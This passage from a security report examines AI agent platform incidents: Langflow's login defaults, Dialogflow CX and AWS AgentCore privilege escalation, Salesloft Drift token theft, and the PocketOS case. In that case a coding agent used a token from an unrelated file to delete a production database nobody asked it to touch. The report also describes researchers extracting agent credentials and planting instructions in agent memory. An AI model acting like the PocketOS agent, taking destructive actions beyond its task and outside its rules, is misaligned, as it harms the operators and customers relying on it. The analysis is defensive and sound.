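The attacks continued after August. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on 1 September that attackers were exploiting another flaw that let them run code without an account.

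### The new default and what it leaves open

According to Langflow's current documentation, official packages and container images now ship with the automatic login off. An owner has to set an administrator password before the server will start, and the server rejects the old default password, "langflow". The maintainers have also tightened other defaults. For example, flows can no longer read arbitrary files on the server, and from version 1.13.2 onward, outside programs must always present the flow owner's key to trigger a flow.

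Updating an old server may leave the automatic login on, because the new default does not override an owner's earlier choice to turn it on explicitly. Turning the login off does not cancel sessions or keys that the server has already issued, so someone who got in earlier may still have access. The documentation lists turning off the login and cancelling existing sessions and keys as separate steps for the owner.

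Langflow's keys are also too broad, because each one has all the permissions of the person who created it. Suppose an administrator creates a key so that a company website can run one flow. That key can also be used to manage users and change the administrator's other flows. If it leaks from the website, whoever finds it has administrator rights. Owners can reduce the damage by creating an ordinary account for the website and issuing the key from there, but the account still has more permissions than running one flow requires. In another mode, meant for automated systems, the whole server uses a single key, which always has administrator rights.

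An administrator can also run code on the server by design, and developers use Langflow partly because they can write their own components. By default, ordinary users who build flows can run code too, so the roles are less separate than their names suggest. Owners can block custom code and the built-in components that execute code. Langflow's documentation calls these settings "authorization controls rather than an isolation boundary" because they control whether code can run but don't limit what it does once it is running. An optional sandbox adds such limits, but only for two of the components that can run code.

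On such a server, the login is the main protection, and it can have flaws too. On 28 October 2026 IBM disclosed four more vulnerabilities in Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, reports that attackers could exploit two of them without an account, and that each had a severity of 9.8. One let outsiders bypass security checks because of faulty authentication, and the other let them run code. Version 1.13.0 fixes both, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

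A third flaw in the same bulletin involved Langflow's built-in AI assistant, which helps users write components. A user with few permissions could get the assistant to write and submit code containing operating system commands. The assistant was a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler, except that a user could direct it in ordinary language.

### The case for easy defaults

There are good reasons to let a developer tool start without a login. Most people who try one work alone and want to see quickly whether it is useful. Requiring a password may only lead them to choose a bad one. Langflow's documentation for version 1.10.0 allowed "administrator" and "password" as credentials for a one-time test. A company that wants to share the tool can be expected to read the instructions first, and Langflow's were clear.

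Changing the default also creates a risk for existing users. Owners who update without preparing may be unable to sign in to the account that holds their flows, because Langflow gave that account a random password and never displayed it. The documented remedy is to turn the automatic login back on temporarily, with access restricted to the local machine. The risk of locking owners out may explain why the maintainers put off the change for several versions.

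The argument holds only if Langflow stays on the machine where it was first installed, and servers were often moved. Moving a prototype to a shared machine is a small step, and people may take it without rereading the documentation. They are also likely to be connecting real data and credentials for the first time, so the automatic login becomes more dangerous just as the original reason for it disappears. IBM's warning about websites weakens the argument further, because it applies even to people who never move the server.

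Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults applies to Langflow's automatic login. An owner who is locked out of Langflow looks for help, but one whose server makes every visitor an administrator may not notice for months.

Langflow could also have required a login without making setup complicated. OpenClaw's setup program, for example, created a token even for local use. Langflow already generated a random password for the automatic account when the owner had not set one. If it had shown the owner that password at the first start and asked for it in the editor, a new user would have had to copy and paste one line.

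## Edit rights and inherited cloud roles on Google and Amazon agent platforms

OpenClaw and Langflow run on machines that their owners manage, and the worst failures there let strangers in without a login. Companies can instead rent an agent platform from a cloud provider, which gives every user an account and checks each request against that user's permissions. In 2026, researchers published ways to turn limited access into much broader access on two such platforms, Google's Dialogflow CX and Bedrock AgentCore from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

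### One edit permission in Dialogflow CX

Companies use Dialogflow CX to build chatbots and voice assistants for customer service, banking and health care. A developer writes a Playbook, which sets out how the agent should handle a conversation. The Playbook can include Code Blocks, pieces of Python that run during the conversation, for instance to fetch data from another system.

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), a security company's report of 7 July, describes how someone who could edit one agent could take over others. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) carried the first news of it. The attacker needed only the permission to update Playbooks, which an administrator can restrict to a single agent. Three features of the platform made that permission so powerful:

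1. Anyone who could edit a Playbook could add a Code Block, and so run Python of their own choosing. Google intended this.
2. The code ran in an environment that Google manages, with no restrictions on what it could do there. It could even replace the program that runs Code Blocks.
3. All agents with Code Blocks in the same project, Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources, shared that environment. Replacing the program therefore affected all of them.

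An attacker could then read customers' conversations and send messages in an agent's name, such as a request to re-enter a password. The replacement program kept running even after the attacker restored the original Code Block, which made the Playbook look normal in the console. Google's logs did not record the change, and customers could not inspect the environment themselves. Some customers use a Google Cloud feature to keep data inside a network perimeter, but it did not stop Code Blocks from sending data out, because they ran outside the perimeter with open internet access.

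The flaw affected only agents with Code Blocks, and no one could exploit it without an account (The Hacker News, 2026). The realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account.

### Why the right to edit is so powerful

An agent acts with its own credentials, and whoever edits it decides what it does with them. An editor who has no access to a customer database can make the agent open it and pass on what it finds, which turns the agent into a confused deputy. Permission to edit an agent therefore gives a person at least as much access as the agent has.

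Permission to edit one agent can give access to others if they share a running environment. Suppose a hospital has three chatbots in one project, for visiting hours, billing and patients' questions. A contractor has permission to edit only the visiting-hours chatbot, which handles nothing sensitive. Before Google's fix, if all three used Code Blocks, the contractor could have read what patients told the chatbot that answers their questions. The hospital's list of permissions would have correctly shown that the contractor had edit rights to only one chatbot, but restricting someone to one agent works only if the agents run separately. The contractor's access would also have grown whenever a colleague added another chatbot to the project, even though nobody had changthe contractor's permissions.

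Google had already repaired related flaws in Dialogflow:

- Developers who could edit webhooks, the connections through which an agent calls other software, could raise their access from one agent to the whole project. Google fixed this in February 2025, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute.
- People who could edit an agent's tools could use Google services they had no permission for, because some tools ran under the platform's own broadly privileged identity, as the security company Tenable found.
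- A user with certain roles could import a malicious Playbook and potentially take over the project. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* dates Google's patch to 15 March 2026.

Amazon had a similar problem. AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) describes how text in one agent's settings could become program code when another user in the same account imported the agent. Platform designers seem to have repeatedly underestimated how much power the right to edit an agent gives.

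Varonis reported the Code Blocks flaw to Google in November 2025. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Customers had to find out for themselves whether anyone had attacked them before then. Google and Varonis advise them to look through past Playbook updates for anything suspicious, and Varonis also suggests reviewing failed requests and checking that someone approved each current Code Block.

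Varonis knows of no attacks before the patch, and PointGuard AI's *One Permission Turns Google Dialogflow CX Into a Rogue Agent* reports that Google had no indication of any. The logs did not record the crucial step, so this is limited reassurance. An attacker may have left no trace except an unusual entry in the Playbook update history.

Varonis also obtained credentials from inside the shared environment. They were of little use because they belonged to a Google-managed account, to which Google had given few privileges. Amazon's hosted agents receive credentials in much the same way, but the customer or a setup tool chooses the permissions.

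### How an Amazon agent receives its role

On AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a program can take on. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, a 2026 report by a company that sells access-management software, explains how a hosted agent gets one:

1. The person who creates the agent chooses its "execution role", or a setup tool creates one.
2. AgentCore starts a small virtual machine for the agent and takes on the role on its behalf.
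3. AgentCore supplies temporary credentials for the role through a service inside that machine.
4. The agent's code collects the credentials and uses them to call a model, read files or do whatever else the role allows.

This spares developers from pasting a permanent key into the agent's code, where it might leak. But any other code on the machine can also collect the credentials, and a thief can use them from another computer until they expire.

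### The package-name flaws

In September 2026 the same company published a way to get such code onto the machine. AgentCore's Code Interpreter is a sandbox where an agent can run code, and Amazon's Python toolkit includes a function that installs software packages there. The researcher Sergio Garcia found that a specially written package name could make the sandbox run commands.

AWS needed two attempts to fix it. The original check rejected a short list of characters but missed one. In April, AWS replaced the list with a stricter pattern in version 1.6.1, but Garcia got past that too. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that version 1.18.1, released in July, also makes the system treat the whole name as plain text. AWS published the two flaws separately, as *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) on 17 June and *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) on 23 July.

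*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an attacker could get credentials only if the attacker could influence the package name, the customer was using a vulnerable version, and the customer had attached a role to the Code Interpreter. The first condition is easier to meet than it may seem, because the name could come from a document the agent was processing or from a package list in someone else's code.

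Garcia got the credentials without breaking out of the sandbox, because they were already inside it. What a thief could do with them depended on the role, and the thief's activity could look like the application's normal activity in AWS's logs.

AWS told customers to install version 1.18.1 or, if they could not, to avoid passing untrusted or model-generated package names to the function. That fallback is hard to follow because an agent that writes code will often choose its own packages. For applications that must accept such names, AWS recommends checking them against strict naming rules first. AWS mentioned no attacks on customers in its July bulletin.

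### What the roles covered

Customers choose the Code Interpreter's role themselves, so what Garcia's method would have exposed depends on the role they chose. For the agents, AWS offered ready-made roles, which two other research teams examined. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the role that AWS's starter toolkit created. Zenity Labs published its findings on a default role on 8 October 2026, and *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes them.

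In the table below, the middle column combines the two teams' findings. The right-hand column applies least privilege to the calendar assistant from the first section, as if AgentCore hosted it.

| Resource | Default roles | Role for the calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and memory | Read and change those of any agent | Its own only |
| Packaged programs, including source code | Download any in the account | Its own only |
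| Other agents | Call any of them | None |
| Code interpreters | Run code in any of them | None |
| Stored keys for outside services | Retrieve them | The calendar key |
| Logs | Find every agent by listing them | Write its own |

An attacker could also combine the permissions. Reading another agent's memory required an identifier, which Unit 42 found in the agent's packaged program, and the role could download that program. Each code interpreter has its own role, so an agent with few permissions could gain more by running code in an interpreter whose role had broader access.

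Zenity's researchers built a simple agent and got it to reveal its own credentials through its chat window. With the default role, those credentials gave access to the other AgentCore agents in the same account and region. They also planted instructions in other agents' long-term memory, which remain after the stolen credentials expire within hours. Permission to write to an agent's memory is therefore a kind of edit right, though an administrator might see it as permission to store data.

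With a narrow role, someone who stole the calendar assistant's credentials could still get the calendar key and read the employee's appointments, but could not reach the payroll agent next to it. BeyondTrust recommends starting from the minimal policy in AWS's documentation and adding only what the work requires. Agents must have a role, but a Code Interpreter that never needs to call AWS can run without one, so it has no role credentials to steal.

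### Where AWS drew the line

AWS told Unit 42 that the roles it creates automatically "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation. According to Cornelißen, when reporters asked about Zenity's work, a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". By this account, customers are responsible for writing a suitable role.

Since February 2026, AWS has nevertheless required a stricter procedure for collecting credentials inside the machine, although code running there can still complete it. Sometime between 22 June and 29 September, AWS also cut back the default role, which Zenity had reported in January. The role can no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's main secrets store.

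AWS is right that only the customer knows what an agent is for, and a default role has to work for programs its designers have never seen. But hardly any new agent needs to read every other agent's conversations, and AWS later removed that permission but kept the default role. Customers who accepted the default without reading the warning got the broad permissions.

AWS's standard audit log records when someone creates an agent, but BeyondTrust notes that customers must turn on additional logging to see who later ran commands on the agent's machine. On 2 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported that AWS had previewed separate identities for individual agents. Until customers can rely on those, an agent's role remains the main limit on what an attacker can do.

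### Four rights

BeyondTrust's earlier report also identifies two AWS permissions that are more powerful than they look. The first lets someone run commands with unlimited rights on a hosted agent's machine, bypassing the model and its safeguards. AWS's ready-made "full access" policy includes this permission, though AWS advises against giving it to people who don't need it. The second lets someone assign a role to a new agent. A person who can also create and run agents could attach a powerful role to their own agent and collect the role's credentials.

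Separating the powers involved in these cases gives four rights:

| Right | What it allows | Permissions that belong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Giving the agent work and reading its replies | Access to one's own conversations |
| Edit | Changing a draft's instructions, tools and code | Writing directly to the agent's memory; running commands on its machine |
| Approve or publish | Putting a reviewed version into service | Importing an agent into a live project |
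| Grant permissions | Choosing the agent's role and credentials, and deciding who holds the other rights | Assigning a role to a new agent |

AWS already treats permission to use an agent as a separate right. When a customer in one account calls an agent in another, AWS requires permission from both accounts. According to AWS's documentation, a user who lacks access has to ask an administrator, so the right to use an agent does not include the right to grant permissions.

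Editing an agent needs to be separate from publishing it because an edit can use all of the agent's access as soon as it goes live. Dialogflow's flaw suggests that this separation works only if drafts run apart from live agents and with test credentials. Otherwise, a harmful Code Block could do damage during testing, before anyone reviews it. The flaw also suggests that each approval must apply to one exact version and that the platform must keep every version, because an attacker may restore the original after a change has caused harm.

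The agent should have none of the last three rights over itself, a limit that the six national cyber agencies also recommend.

### The four rights in a team of three

A hypothetical dental practice has a hosted booking assistant. Lena built it, Omar works at the front desk, and Ruth manages the practice and owns the cloud account. All three use the assistant. Lena also edits it, and Ruth approves new versions and grants permissions.

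If an attacker takes over Lena's account, they can rewrite the draft and test it on invented patients, but Ruth still has to approve it before it reaches real ones. If Lena could also publish, the attacker would have patients' conversations within minutes. Letting Lena choose the assistant's role would be even worse, because the attacker could both write the code and decide what it can access.

Ruth's account is more dangerous than Lena's because Ruth can give herself the right to edit and then do everything alone, which is the problem Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated with O'Hara. The practice can reduce the risk by giving Ruth a separate, seldom-used account for granting permissions and by having Omar confirm each change. Omar can do this without understanding cloud roles, by asking Ruth whether she made the request.

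A harder problem is that Ruth cannot read Python, so her approval of Lena's code may be a formality, and she will probably stop looking closely after the tenth harmless update. She can judge a short list of changes to the assistant's access, such as a new tool or outside address. For the code itself, the practice has to rely more on the narrow role, which limits what a bad update can do even if she approves it.

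The arrangement also has to work while Ruth is on holiday. If the assistant starts double-booking patients, Lena should be able to switch it off or restore the last approved version by herself, provided that version has no known security flaw. A new version can wait for Ruth, or Omar can approve it if the practice has named him as her deputy.

If Lena ran the practice alone, she would hold all four rights. Separate accounts for daily work and for granting permissions would still help, because a thief who got into the daily account could not add permissions to the assistant's role. They would not protect her from her own mistakes, since nobody else would check a change before it went live.

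## PocketOS: a production database deleted with an account-wide token

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms and similar businesses. The agent was doing legitimate work when it found a token with far more access than PocketOS realized. No attacker was involved, and nobody had planted an instruction for the agent to follow.

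PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. It had a staging environment for testing and a production environment, the live system that customers use. The agent's task concerned only staging.

### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. It hit a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage disk that holds a database's files. It needed a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single request to Railway's programming interface (API), and in about nine seconds the production data was gone. The backups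 seemed to be gone too.

Within ten minutes, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental offices that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients reconstruct newer reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

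Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's on the main points: the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and the API handled the request like one from any script with a valid token. Abdelwahab adds that the token was account-scoped, the broadest kind Railway issues.

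### The agent's own explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, also listed the safety rules the agent had broken.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, points out that a model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from the material in front of it, which here included the rules. The agent may really have made the guess about staging, but it could have written much the same reply if something else had led to the deletion.

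Crane confirms that the rules in the reply match Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own, so the rules existed but did not prevent the request. One rule was also narrower than Crane's account suggests, because it prohibited destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, and so did not cover storage volumes. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults are meant to avoid such gaps.

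### Could Crane have made a narrower token?

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replied that "the right scope existed", but conceded that Railway's interface did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

Railway groups its customers' systems into workspaces, which usually belong to a team. A workspace contains projects, and each project has one or more environments, such as staging and production. In early December 2026, Railway's *Public API* still listed the four kinds of access that Abdelwahab described after the incident.

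| Kind of access | What it covers | Would it have stopped this deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner may do, in every workspace | No; the agent used one |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | No, if the production database was in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Probably, if issued for staging; no, if issued for production |
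| OAuth | Workspaces or projects the user selects, with viewer, member or admin rights | Yes with viewer or member rights; no with admin rights |

Crane was wrong that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one environment. Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens with that limit in August 2025, eight months before the deletion. None of the three kinds of token that customers create in the dashboard can be restricted to particular operations, so Crane was largely right on that point.

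A token can be limited by resource, for example to everything in staging, or by operation, for example to changing domains but deleting nothing. PocketOS's domains presumably led to its live service, so a token for managing them had to work in production, where the database also was. A project token for production would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but it could still have deleted this volume. The Daily WTF reached the same conclusion after going through Railway's token-creation process. Abdelwahab's "right scope" would therefore have saved the database only if the domain work had been in staging.

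Even a staging token might not have prevented the deletion. The table assumes that Railway would have recognized the volume as part of production and refused the request. That is less certain if the two environments shared a volume, a possibility the agent raised in its reply.

OAuth, which Railway (2026) had announced in January, came closest to what Crane needed. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* ties OAuth permissions to users' platform roles, and according to Railway's *Feedback* page on roles, members can configure services but cannot delete services, volumes or projects. Member rights would probably have been enough to manage domains. But OAuth is meant for outside applications that act on behalf of users. A developer has to register an application and send each user through a consent page, which few people would do for one small domain script.

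PocketOS had a simpler workaround, which was to use a token belonging to a second user with the member role. An account token can do only what its owner is authorized to do, so that token should not have been able to delete the volume. The same workaround limits Langflow's keys. In both cases, customers have no reason to try it until they know that the token is too powerful.

### How the broad token becomes the easy one

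Anyone who selects "No workspace" when creating a token on Railway's account page gets an account token, the most powerful kind, though the label could easily suggest the opposite. After the incident, Railway promised to re-examine this part of the interface, but its documentation still described the same option in December.

Narrow tokens also can't do some ordinary jobs. In September 2026, a user called 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that a project token can create and delete a volume but cannot rename one. In outbreakca's thread *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, an experienced forum member advised that some changes to a service's settings need at least a workspace token. Railway tells customers in *Access groups* to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. So a developer whose narrow token causes an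 error may have to replace it with one that can delete every database the team has.

Customers have asked for tokens with narrower permissions. One, brezzy1337, suggested in *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability* that Railway offer tokens that could only read, only create, or only perform operations on an approved list. A Railway employee replied that an OAuth token needs admin rights to delete a service, while a personal token skips that check and relies on its owner's role. The software therefore already distinguishes deletion from other operations, at least for OAuth, but Railway would have to extend that distinction to the tokens people keep in scripts.

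In August 2026, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to protect production from an agent. The accepted answer was that Railway still had none. It recommended Railway's MCP server and custom instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS already had similar instructions when its database was deleted.

The MCP server is an improvement for agents that use it. Users log in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects to share, and the server issues short-lived tokens that don't have to be stored in a file. Crane's claim that the server was as unrestricted as the domain token was therefore too strong. Abdelwahab's claim that its fixed list of tools makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue" is also too strong. PocketOS's agent took a token from a file and called the API directly, without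 using the MCP server. Any agent that can run commands could do the same, even if its owner has also connected it to the MCP server.

Customers on Railway's Enterprise plan can restrict production to administrators, according to Railway's *Environment RBAC*. That would not have stopped the agent either, because under Railway's roles, a token that could delete a volume must have belonged to someone with administrator rights.

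### Tokens in files an agent can read

Once the agent had found the token, it did not matter what Crane had intended it for. A coding agent that runs commands on a developer's machine can generally open any file the developer can, including configuration files, old scripts and notes. It therefore has the combined permissions of every working credential in those files, whatever tools its owner meant to give it. The calendar assistant in the first section had the same weakness once it could run commands.

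Developers have left credentials in files for decades, and people with access to those files have mostly left the credentials alone. A colleague who found Crane's domain token while fixing a problem in staging would probably have asked what it was for. An agent trying to finish its task may try whatever might work, although one incident is not enough to tell how often models do this.

The most dependable remedy is to run the agent in a separate environment, such as a container, that holds only the credentials for the current task. If PocketOS's agent had found only a staging token, it could have damaged staging and perhaps no more. Moving a production token to a different folder on the same machine would do much less. Deleting unused tokens also helps, as does setting expiry dates so that forgotten tokens stop working. Railway unintentionally disabled its customers' forgotten tokens when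 it cancelled all customer tokens on 21 October 2026 after an unrelated attack. In that attack, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), one of Railway's internal systems accepted a build credential meant for other work.

### Why the dashboard had an undo and the API did not

A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision. Railway queued the deletion and emailed a link for restoring the data. Unattended programs did not get this safeguard because they used the API, which deleted volumes at once. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always carried out whatever an authenticated caller requested, and that customers' automated scripts relied on this.

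Railway had a warning eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April, a customer was repairing a database that would not start because it had two volumes in the same place. The customer deleted the wrong one through the API and lost the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window for undoing a deletion covered only the dashboard, and that deletion through the API was permanent. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* did warn that such deletions were permanent. The customer described the mistake as their own and mentioned no agent.

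PocketOS's backups disappeared from view because Railway tied them to the volume. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Well before the incident, a customer called tlonny had asked how to avoid this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Crane concluded that Railway kept the backups on the same disk as the data, but Abdelwahab says the deletion extended to the backups in Railway's system, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" of every customer's data in case a data center fails, even if the customer hasn't set up any backups.

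Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion, according to a message from Crane that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces. The recovery was apparently complete. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway restored. PocketOS could not have counted on recovery, since a Railway employee had told another customer two weeks earlier that such a deletion was permanent.

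Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as dashboard deletions, a change it announced in *Changelog #0288* on 1 May. It also delayed the deletion of backups, but in December Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway advises customers to keep separate exports of their databases, because its volume backups are not meant to protect against deletion of the volume.

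### What a delay can and cannot do

Delayed deletion is a useful second safeguard because it works whatever caused the mistake. It would have protected PocketOS even though the token was too broad and the model did not follow its instructions. It would also have saved antjanlaban's data, which a narrower token would not have done, because the customer intended to delete a volume and needed permission for it.

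A delay on deleting volumes helps only if someone notices the deletion in time and the restoration works, and the service stays down until the data is back. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, published anonymously in mid-2026, describes a failed attempt to retrieve a development database from a volume in Railway's deletion queue. The delay also doesn't protect customers if an agent erases records inside a database or sends them to the wrong person.

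Crane wanted a stricter safeguard, in which the API would refuse to delete anything until someone typed the volume's name or approved the request through another channel. Programmers on the forum Hacker News objected that an agent would type the name or send the second request itself. They were right about a confirmation that the agent can complete alone. Such a confirmation might still catch some errors if the agent learned from Railway's reply, before continuing, that the volume belonged to production. Approval from a person through a separate channel is a stronger check, but it would stop the unattended scripts that Railway's other customers run.

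Other cloud companies offer intermediate options. Commenters in the same thread said that Amazon lets customers put "deletion protection" on some resources, so that deleting them first takes a separate request to remove the protection, and that Google can keep a database's backups for some days after the database is deleted. Deletion protection is less useful if the token that can delete the database can also remove the protection, and OpenClaw's confirmation step had the same flaw.

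### Who was at fault

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Many replies on Hacker News blamed Crane, often harshly, and others blamed the model. Each view explains a different part of what happened.

The model's behavior explains why the agent requested the deletion. Crane had paid for the most capable model available and given it explicit rules, but it deleted a volume nobody had asked it to touch. A better model might have stopped at the credential mismatch and asked for help. Cursor also advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems. The Daily WTF counters that Cursor's documentation guarantees less than Crane believed, and that the main protection for other companies' tools is a person's approval, which customers can turn off. Crane does not say whether PocketOS let the agent run commands without asking. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor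 or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

But a model's mistake does not explain why the request succeeded. Crane makes this point too, and argues that safety instructions to a model are only advice and that the API and tokens have to enforce the limits.

PocketOS's own choices explain why the agent could reach the token and why the company had no recent backup elsewhere. The Daily WTF is right that a business should know where its backups are, and that even a token meant only for domains should not be kept in a file that anyone on the project can open. The criticism that Crane should have chosen the right permissions is less fair, because a domains-only token did not exist and the workarounds were obscure.

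Railway's design let one request with a domain token delete a database and left PocketOS unable to undo it. Of the companies involved, only Railway could fix both problems for every customer. Within about a week, it added a way to undo such deletions, but more than seven months later it still had no token limited to managing domains. If Crane created the same token today and an agent found it, the agent could still delete the production volume, and PocketOS would have about two days to notice and undo the deletion.

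## Salesloft Drift: customer systems opened with stolen integration tokens

PocketOS kept its dangerous token in one of its own files, but when a company connects an outside AI product to its records, the vendor usually keeps the token in a system the company cannot inspect. In August 2025, a thief used tokens stolen from one such vendor, Salesloft, to copy customer records from many companies.

### Why Drift had standing access

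Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. According to Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep*, it connects to a company's customer database to capture and track sales opportunities. For many companies that database is Salesforce, which can also hold support requests. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let website visitors contact it.

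A visitor may start a chat when no employee is there to log in to Salesforce, so an administrator approves the connection once and Drift stores OAuth tokens that let it reach the records at any time. In practice, anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud account could also get into its customers' Salesforce accounts, though SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably thought of Drift as an approved app within Salesforce.

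### From a code repository to customers' records

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code. The intruder downloaded code and added a guest user, then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' integrations.

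According to SpecterOps, the intruder could move from GitHub to Amazon because Salesloft kept its software deployment secrets in GitHub. Mandiant's final summary is consistent with this, since it describes the intruder searching for secrets and copying them. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or why the company stored the tokens where it did. Mandiant's summary, accurate as of 30 September, does not explain either point.

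Google's threat intelligence group reported that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 to 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The thief copied records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Google concluded that the thief's main aim was to collect credentials.

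Cloudflare published the most detailed account by an affected customer. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days studying how much data the system held and how the support team worked. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs.

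The stolen text did not include attachments, but customers sometimes paste keys or logs into a support request. A company that did not use Drift could therefore have a credential stolen through a supplier that did. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious activity involving them.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Some later accounts describe all 700 as compromised, which goes further than Google did. By early September, only 22 had confirmed an impact, according to a later report in The Hacker News. That count is a minimum, because other affected companies may not have disclosed it.

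Salesloft first said the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thief also had tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. The email tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the thief could not use them to open other mailboxes at the same company.

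### Why the thief needed no password

The weak point in Drift was the store of tokens behind the product. The thief took tokens from it and presented them directly to Salesforce and Google, without going through the chatbot. The attack would therefore have worked even if the model had resisted every prompt injection and the tools it could call had been limited.

A stolen token works because of how an OAuth connection normally operates:

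1. An administrator logs in to Salesforce with a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone.
2. The administrator approves Drift's request for access.
3. Salesforce issues an access token and a refresh token to Drift.
4. Drift sends the access token with each request. When it expires, Drift uses the refresh token to get a new one.

Salesforce checks the password and the second factor only in step 1. Drift cannot read a code from the administrator's phone, so in step 4 Salesforce accepts the token in place of a login, no matter who sends it. Konthalapally, in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue*, notes that the thief had both access and refresh tokens and so bypassed multi-factor login.

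### What customers and vendors could each limit

Customers could have reduced the loss in several ways, but some protections required Salesloft or Salesforce to act.

| Limit | What a customer could do | What needed Salesloft or Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer record types | Give Drift's account access only to the records it needs | Salesloft: design Drift to work with less access |
| Shorter life | Set session timeouts in Salesforce | Salesloft: keep refresh tokens apart from access tokens |
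| Known machines | Accept requests only from Drift's network addresses | Salesloft: publish the addresses; both: support tokens tied to a key |
| Volume | Watch for large exports | Salesforce: enforce a low cap for each integration |
| Quick revocation | Disconnect Drift | Both: cancel every customer's tokens at once and warn customers |
| Safer storage | Avoid connecting Drift to sensitive systems | Salesloft: protect the store |

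The most effective way to limit the types of records an outside application can read is not to connect it. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce. Its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down its own copy of Drift and all the integrations in April, four months before the thefts. Even when a company needs the connection, a chatbot that records new inquiries should not need to read years of old support cases. Cloudflare now advises companies to check that each outside application has only the minimum access it needs, and never to let a vendor use an administrator's account.

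Of these limits, accepting requests only from known machines has the best evidence, because it stopped a real attack. Okta, which sells login and identity software, also used Drift. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), someone tried to use a stolen but valid Drift token to access its Salesforce system, and the attempt failed because the request came from an unauthorized network address.

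Other customers could have set the same restriction. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Salesloft had published Drift's IP address ranges before the attack, and Salesforce let customers restrict connected applications by address. The setup took Okta considerable work, because it also restricted its employees' access and had to send their traffic through a private network with fixed addresses. Many other software vendors do not offer such restrictions.

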